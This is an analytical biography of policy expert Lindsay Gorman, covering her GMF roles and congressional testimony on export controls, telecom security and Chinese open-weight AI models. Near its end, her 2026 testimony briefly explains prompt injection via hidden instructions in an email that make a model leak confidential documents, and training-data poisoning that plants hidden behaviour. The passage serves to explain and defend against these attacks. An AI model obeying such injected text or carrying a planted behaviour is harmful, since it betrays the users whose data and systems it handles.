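As a fellow, Gorman had wanted a group of ten democracies to coordinate on technical standards. In office, she defended the administration's "modular approach", which used a separate forum for each set of partners. When the Brookings moderator asked why the administration had not created a single club of ten or twelve technologically advanced democracies, she answered that the modular approach was flexible and already producing results.

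Madan agreed, mainly because smaller groups could move faster. She argued that including India would deadlock talks on rules that keep data inside a country, and that the EU and India might side together against the United States on privacy. Separate groups also let a country cooperate on one subject without appearing to choose between Washington and Beijing. Schaake feared that coalitions built around a particular technology, which favour countries that already have it, would leave out democracies in the developing world and some former Soviet states. Gorman accepted this point and called for "an open door" to such countries, the remark that Inside U.S. Trade chose for its headline. She did not explain how a forum with four members, or one between the United States and the EU, would admit them.

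Madan also raised a problem for her own side of the argument, which was that someone had to connect the work of the separate groups and governments had limited staff to do it. For example, the TTC and the Quad each had a contact group on technical standards, but Japan and India were not in the TTC and the EU was not in the Quad. A common democratic position in a standards body would have required American officials to carry proposals between the two.

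## Return to the German Marshall Fund, testimony to Congress and departure

### From the Alliance for Securing Democracy to GMF Technology

Gorman returned to the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) in a more senior position. By June 2023 she was senior fellow for emerging technologies and head of its Technology and Geopolitics Team, according to USCC. The team studied how democracies could compete with autocracies, chiefly China, in fields such as AI and quantum information. It also developed a trial method to measure how far a country's digital technology is under Chinese control.

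In April 2024, GMF launched GMF Technology, a programme that combined ASD's technology specialists with staff from the former GMF Digital, according to its *GMF 2024 Annual Report*. Gorman became its managing director. GMF still called her an ASD senior fellow on 13 February, and a 1 July copy of its *Emerging Technologies* page gives the new title, so the promotion probably came with the launch. She seems to have had no direct predecessor, because the unit was new. The nearest equivalent is Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador to the OECD. GMF had earlier hired her to start a technology policy programme, as it announced in *Former OECD Ambassador Karen Kornbluh to Initiate GMF Technology Policy Program*.

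In February 2024 the Rockefeller Foundation gave ASD $1 million for two initiatives, according to the German Marshall Fund's *GMF Launches Project to Pioneer Novel Technologies that Strengthen Democratic Resilience* (2024). Gorman led the one on elections, which began before the programme and became one of its main projects. Her team wanted newsrooms to adopt content credentials, which are records of how someone produced or altered an image, including with AI. A reader who doubts a photograph of a candidate can click an icon on it to see the record. An image without a record may still be genuine, so the method is most useful when many publishers adopt it.

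The team started with Mexico's general election that June. It worked with the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and Obturador MX, a Mexican photojournalism agency, to build an online collection of authenticated images from elections in Mexico, India, Canada and the United States. The project was a practical trial of what the White House had called "democracy-affirming technologies". It is some evidence that the method works, but the annual report gives no figure for how many newsrooms adopted it afterwards.

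Another project, the Transatlantic Technology Exchange, took 12 members of the European Parliament to Austin, Sacramento and Washington for a week in 2024. One of them was Dragoș Tudorache, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament as a rapporteur. Project Liberty Institute's *PLI Partners with German Marshall Fund and Stiftung Mercator to Foster Transatlantic Tech Dialogue* (2025) announced plans for a return visit by American policymakers in 2025, with support from two other organisations.

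Alongside her GMF work, Gorman was a "venture scientist" at Deep Science Ventures, which creates science companies. It starts with a change it wants to see in the world and recruits founders to pursue it, whereas most science companies start with a discovery that needs a use. Gorman disclosed the post to the Senate in January 2024 but had not mentioned it in her testimony the previous June. GMF's biographies describe her focus there as AI and biotechnology but do not name a company she helped to start. By May 2026, GMF had dropped the post from her biography, which may mean that the post had ended.

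### Testimony on allies and public research

Gorman's June 2023 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is the fullest record of her views after she left government. She said that American and European policies on China were converging from different starting points. The United States had moved faster on defensive tools aimed at China, such as export controls, while Europe preferred rules for companies of every nationality. She thought each side could learn from the other. Congress could pass a general privacy law like Europe's. European officials were beginning to see that neutral rules were not enough for critical infrastructure such as 5G.

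She also proposed a joint American and European centre to measure how much technology was leaking to China, because she believed Europe did not understand its losses well. In one case she cited, hackers backed by the Chinese state targeted at least 30 multinational companies and stole designs for fighter jets, missiles and medicines.

Gorman also worried about AI's effect on free expression. Draft Chinese rules from April 2023 required generative AI to reflect "socialist core values", and she warned that Western companies might accommodate such censorship. The image generator Midjourney already blocked pictures of Xi Jinping while allowing satire of other leaders. She wanted the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and the G7 to take up the issue, which she thought might be overlooked amid worries about deepfakes and human extinction.

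Also in 2023, Gorman testified before the House Select Committee on China and argued for publicly funded research, citing the Urban Challenge, the driverless car race she had entered as a student. She described it as a "government-driven garage project" whose technology later reached ordinary vehicles. She also credited the iPhone's touch screen and GPS, and the internet itself, to publicly funded scientists. These examples show that public money can produce important technology, but not how often it does, because they are all successes. Her written testimony also called for an "analytical cell" to measure the competition with China, an idea she developed further the following January.

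### Export controls for general-purpose technologies

On 18 January 2024, Gorman told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls designed to stop weapons proliferation were outdated, and gave three reasons why they did not suit newer technologies.

The first was that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology have no clear line between civilian and military use. A quantum computer that speeds up chemistry research could also break the encryption that protects communications with submarines. The methods that produce a cancer therapy could also produce a pandemic pathogen. Gorman compared AI to the internal combustion engine, for which a threshold like the one for uranium would make no sense.

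Her second reason was China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies and the armed forces share talent, research and infrastructure. Even if a Chinese buyer intends a civilian use, American officials cannot be confident that the technology will stay in civilian hands.

Third, many of the dangers were nonmilitary, such as human rights abuses, technical standards that embodied autocratic values, and dependence on Chinese supply chains. A system based only on whether a product could help build a weapon would miss them.

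These reasons make a good case for broader controls, but if officials cannot separate military from civilian uses, a rule strict enough to stop the military ones will also block many civilian ones. Gorman accepted a broad aim, saying that the United States and its allies had to control "capabilities, not only technologies".

Her main example was the export controls that the United States imposed on 7 October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking tools and the help of American specialists. AI also needs data and algorithms, but hardware is the easiest of the three to control. Even so, she saw gaps in the controls. Smugglers were moving chips into China, and Chinese developers could rent equivalent computing power through the cloud. Germany had not adopted similar controls, although its companies supplied lasers and optics to ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking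 machines.

Gorman cited biotechnology as an example of a danger that officials had seen too late. In 2012 the US committee that screens foreign investment cleared the Chinese company BGI to buy Complete Genomics, a Californian firm. The United States later put several BGI affiliates on the Entity List, which places special export restrictions on foreign organisations, over genetic surveillance and possible military use. Most of BGI's more than 200 subsidiaries worldwide were still not on the list. Gorman called the episode a "complete failure of imagination".

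She therefore proposed a National Technology Competitiveness Analysis Center, modelled on the government's counterterrorism and counterintelligence centres. It would sit in the Commerce Department and report to the secretary's office, with a secondary reporting line to the Director of National Intelligence. Its staff, drawn from the national laboratories, the Defense Department, industry and the intelligence agencies, would forecast important technologies, estimate how soon China could make its own versions, and study whether earlier controls had worked. A separate group would run economic war games in which one team tries a restriction and another plays the Chinese response.

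Gorman also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The bureau had identified more than $53 million in unfunded needs for 2023 and $14 million for 2024. She suggested software that could link shell companies to their listed owners, and location tags inside controlled hardware.

The main objection Gorman addressed in her testimony came from industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the National Foreign Trade Council had argued in 2019 that controls imposed by the United States alone would hurt American companies, because China would buy the same products from foreign competitors. Gorman largely agreed, but said the damage depended on how far American companies dominated a market and how quickly others could replace them. She concluded that allies had to act together.

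Her model for doing so was investment screening. A 2018 law had directed the US Treasury to share information with allies, give them technical help and offer easier treatment to countries with strong screening of their own. The number of EU members with screening systems rose from 11 in 2017 to 21 in October 2023, and Gorman called the effort a "resounding success", though incomplete. The increase shows that allies can adopt similar tools within a few years, but it is unclear how much American help contributed, because the European Commission was also encouraging its members to screen investments. Export controls are harder to coordinate than investment screening, because a government that joins them gives up sales by its own companies. The proposed centre could at least have tested the industry's objection case by case, by estimating how soon a foreign supplier would fill each gap.

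### From secure networks to AI-enabled attacks

In February 2024, Gorman testified before the House communications subcommittee about the security of telecommunications networks, a subject from her years as a fellow. In *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*, she warned that 6G would connect far more devices than 5G and give intruders more ways in. A connected car, for example, could reveal visits to a therapist or where someone's children play soccer. Her five recommendations included funding for international 6G research centres, an intelligence assessment of 6G's security, and a privacy law that would require data brokers to register and to disclose foreign ties.

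Gorman now had stronger evidence of a Chinese threat than in 2020. American agencies had just reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had been inside US networks for up to five years, apparently so that it could disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. Gorman took this as a reason to distrust Chinese suppliers. But the intrusions support her view of China's intentions more than her remedy, because she did not link them to Chinese equipment, and a country that replaces all its Huawei hardware still has to keep hackers out of what it buys instead.

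She also said she had begun her career at Bell Labs, building cryptographic protocols for internet telephony, a detail that GMF's biographies omit.

Gorman returned to the same subcommittee on 22 July 2026, by then concerned mainly about AI. In *Testimony of Lindsay Gorman*, Gorman (2026) argued that AI risked shifting the balance in cyber conflict towards the attacker. The AI company Anthropic had reported in March that attackers were conducting more operations autonomously and using AI in complex stages of their work. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found that, once it had access to the network, it could attack small, weakly defended business systems without human help.

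AI can also help defenders find vulnerabilities and detect intrusions, but Gorman argued that defenders often fail for reasons that better software doesn't fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already publishes a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, yet many systems remain unpatched because their owners have other priorities. If AI lets both sides find the same flaw in an hour, the attacker can use it at once, while a hospital may need weeks to approve, test and install the repair. Gorman expected attackers to gain the advantage unless government and industry mounted a response at least ten times as ambitious as before.

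This is a plausible explanation of why equal access to AI could produce unequal results. The British test is more limited evidence. It involved weak systems that an attacker had already entered, so it does not show that a well-defended network would fall.

AI systems also give intruders new ways in. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email, to make it reveal confidential documents. The danger is greater with an AI agent, which may have permission to run programs on its user's device. Attackers can also corrupt training data to plant a hidden behaviour. Gorman expected that developers of "world models", which learn how the physical world works, would eventually want huge amounts of video from homes, factories and military sites. Collecting it would require more surveillance and create more data to steal.

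Her main remedy was to make developers of the most powerful models meet mandatory requirements for safety and security testing, development and responsible deployment, with added controls on models relevant to cyberattacks or national security. She called two parts of a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a "strong starting point". She also wanted a centre where companies and government would share information about threats to AI systems, like those that exist for other industries.

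When members questioned her, Gorman added that Congress had to mandate cybersecurity standards for AI, according to *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Expanding Threat Landscape* by the law firm Wiley. Wiley advises companies on AI regulation, and one of its partners also testified at the hearing. The firm pointed to a lighter alternative, in which companies work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on risk frameworks that can keep up with the technology. Gorman's point about unpatched systems is a good argument against a purely voluntary approach, because publishing good advice has not been enough. But she did not say how lawmakers should define the "highest-powered" models, and a fixed definition could soon be out of date.

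### Chinese and American open-weight models

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had released capable open-weight models, while the leading American models remained mostly closed. Gorman saw a security risk in the Chinese models, because flaws in them are hard to find, and a commercial risk, because other countries might come to depend on them. Some American start-ups were already using Chinese models to save money.

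She proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which already keeps a list of telecommunications equipment it considers a security risk, develop a strategy for AI with three levels of restriction:

| Where the Chinese model is used | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Federal and state government, and government contractors | A ban |
| Companies with valuable technology, in fields such as telecommunications, quantum computing, pharmaceuticals and robotics | Tax credits and faster security reviews for choosing alternatives |
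| Companies in less sensitive fields | Official guidelines on hosting, testing and access to data |

Under this scheme, a defence contractor could not use DeepSeek, a drug company would have a financial reason to avoid it, and a furniture shop could use it with official advice. Most small companies could keep using DeepSeek, which partly answers the objection that restrictions would deprive them of cheap AI. Contractors would bear the cost of the ban, and taxpayers would fund the credits.

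The guidelines on hosting could matter most in practice. A company that uses a Chinese chatbot over the internet may be sending its data to China. If it downloads the model and runs it on its own isolated servers, that risk is much smaller, though the model could still contain a hidden flaw. A blanket ban in government would treat both cases the same way.

Gorman also wanted the United States to offer a better alternative to the Chinese models. She compared the situation to the early internet, when American researchers built open protocols and American companies then made fortunes from products that used them. She asked Congress to encourage low-cost American competitors, give academic and nonprofit developers computing power, and make the National AI Research Resource permanent in law. She also proposed financing American open-weight models abroad through the government's AI export programme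 and forming a consortium with allies. According to Wiley, several members shared her concern about competition and asked how American AI could remain affordable and attractive to other countries.

This plan is in some tension with her warning about cyberattacks, because criminals can download American open-weight models too, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. Gorman proposed that the Commerce Department write security standards for open-weight models and that independent organisations evaluate the popular ones. But a model becomes popular only after many people have downloaded it, so preventing the most dangerous releases would require testing before release. Her proposed duties for the most powerful models could require such testing.

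Her last recommendation was to rebuild trust with allies. European politicians were debating whether the United States could use a "kill switch" to cut off technology Europe depended on, and some wanted to move away from American suppliers. Gorman had raised much the same worry about Huawei in 2020. Europeans may therefore be reluctant to buy even a cheap American model, although open weights would help, since a customer who has downloaded a model can keep running it.

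At the time of the hearing, the subcommittee was considering six bills, including the AI for Secure Networks Act, which concerns AI-driven attacks on telecommunications. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, reported that members did not immediately vote on any of them and expected further deliberation. It also reported that the FCC had voted to remove Biden-era cybersecurity rules for telecommunications companies, and that the Trump administration preferred incentives. Gorman's call for mandatory standards went against both policies.

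### Departure from GMF

Gorman probably left GMF before the July 2026 hearing. She had introduced herself as the leader of a team there in her four earlier statements, but this time she mentioned no current employer. The witness list for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Legislative Hearing on Protecting Communications Networks and Improving Connectivity* (2026) describes her only as a former senior policy advisor in the Biden White House.

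GMF's website still listed her as managing director on 23 May, which suggests that she left in the two months before the hearing. But staff pages can be out of date, so she may have left earlier. There appears to be no public announcement of when or why she left, or of a new post.

ASD had closed some months earlier, merging into the American branch of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, on 1 January 2026, according to ASD's announcement, *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*. The merger does not by itself explain Gorman's departure, because she and ASD's other technology specialists had moved to GMF Technology in 2024.

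Outside biographies do not establish the date either. In July 2026 the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference, still listed her as managing director at GMF and a venture scientist at Deep Science Ventures.
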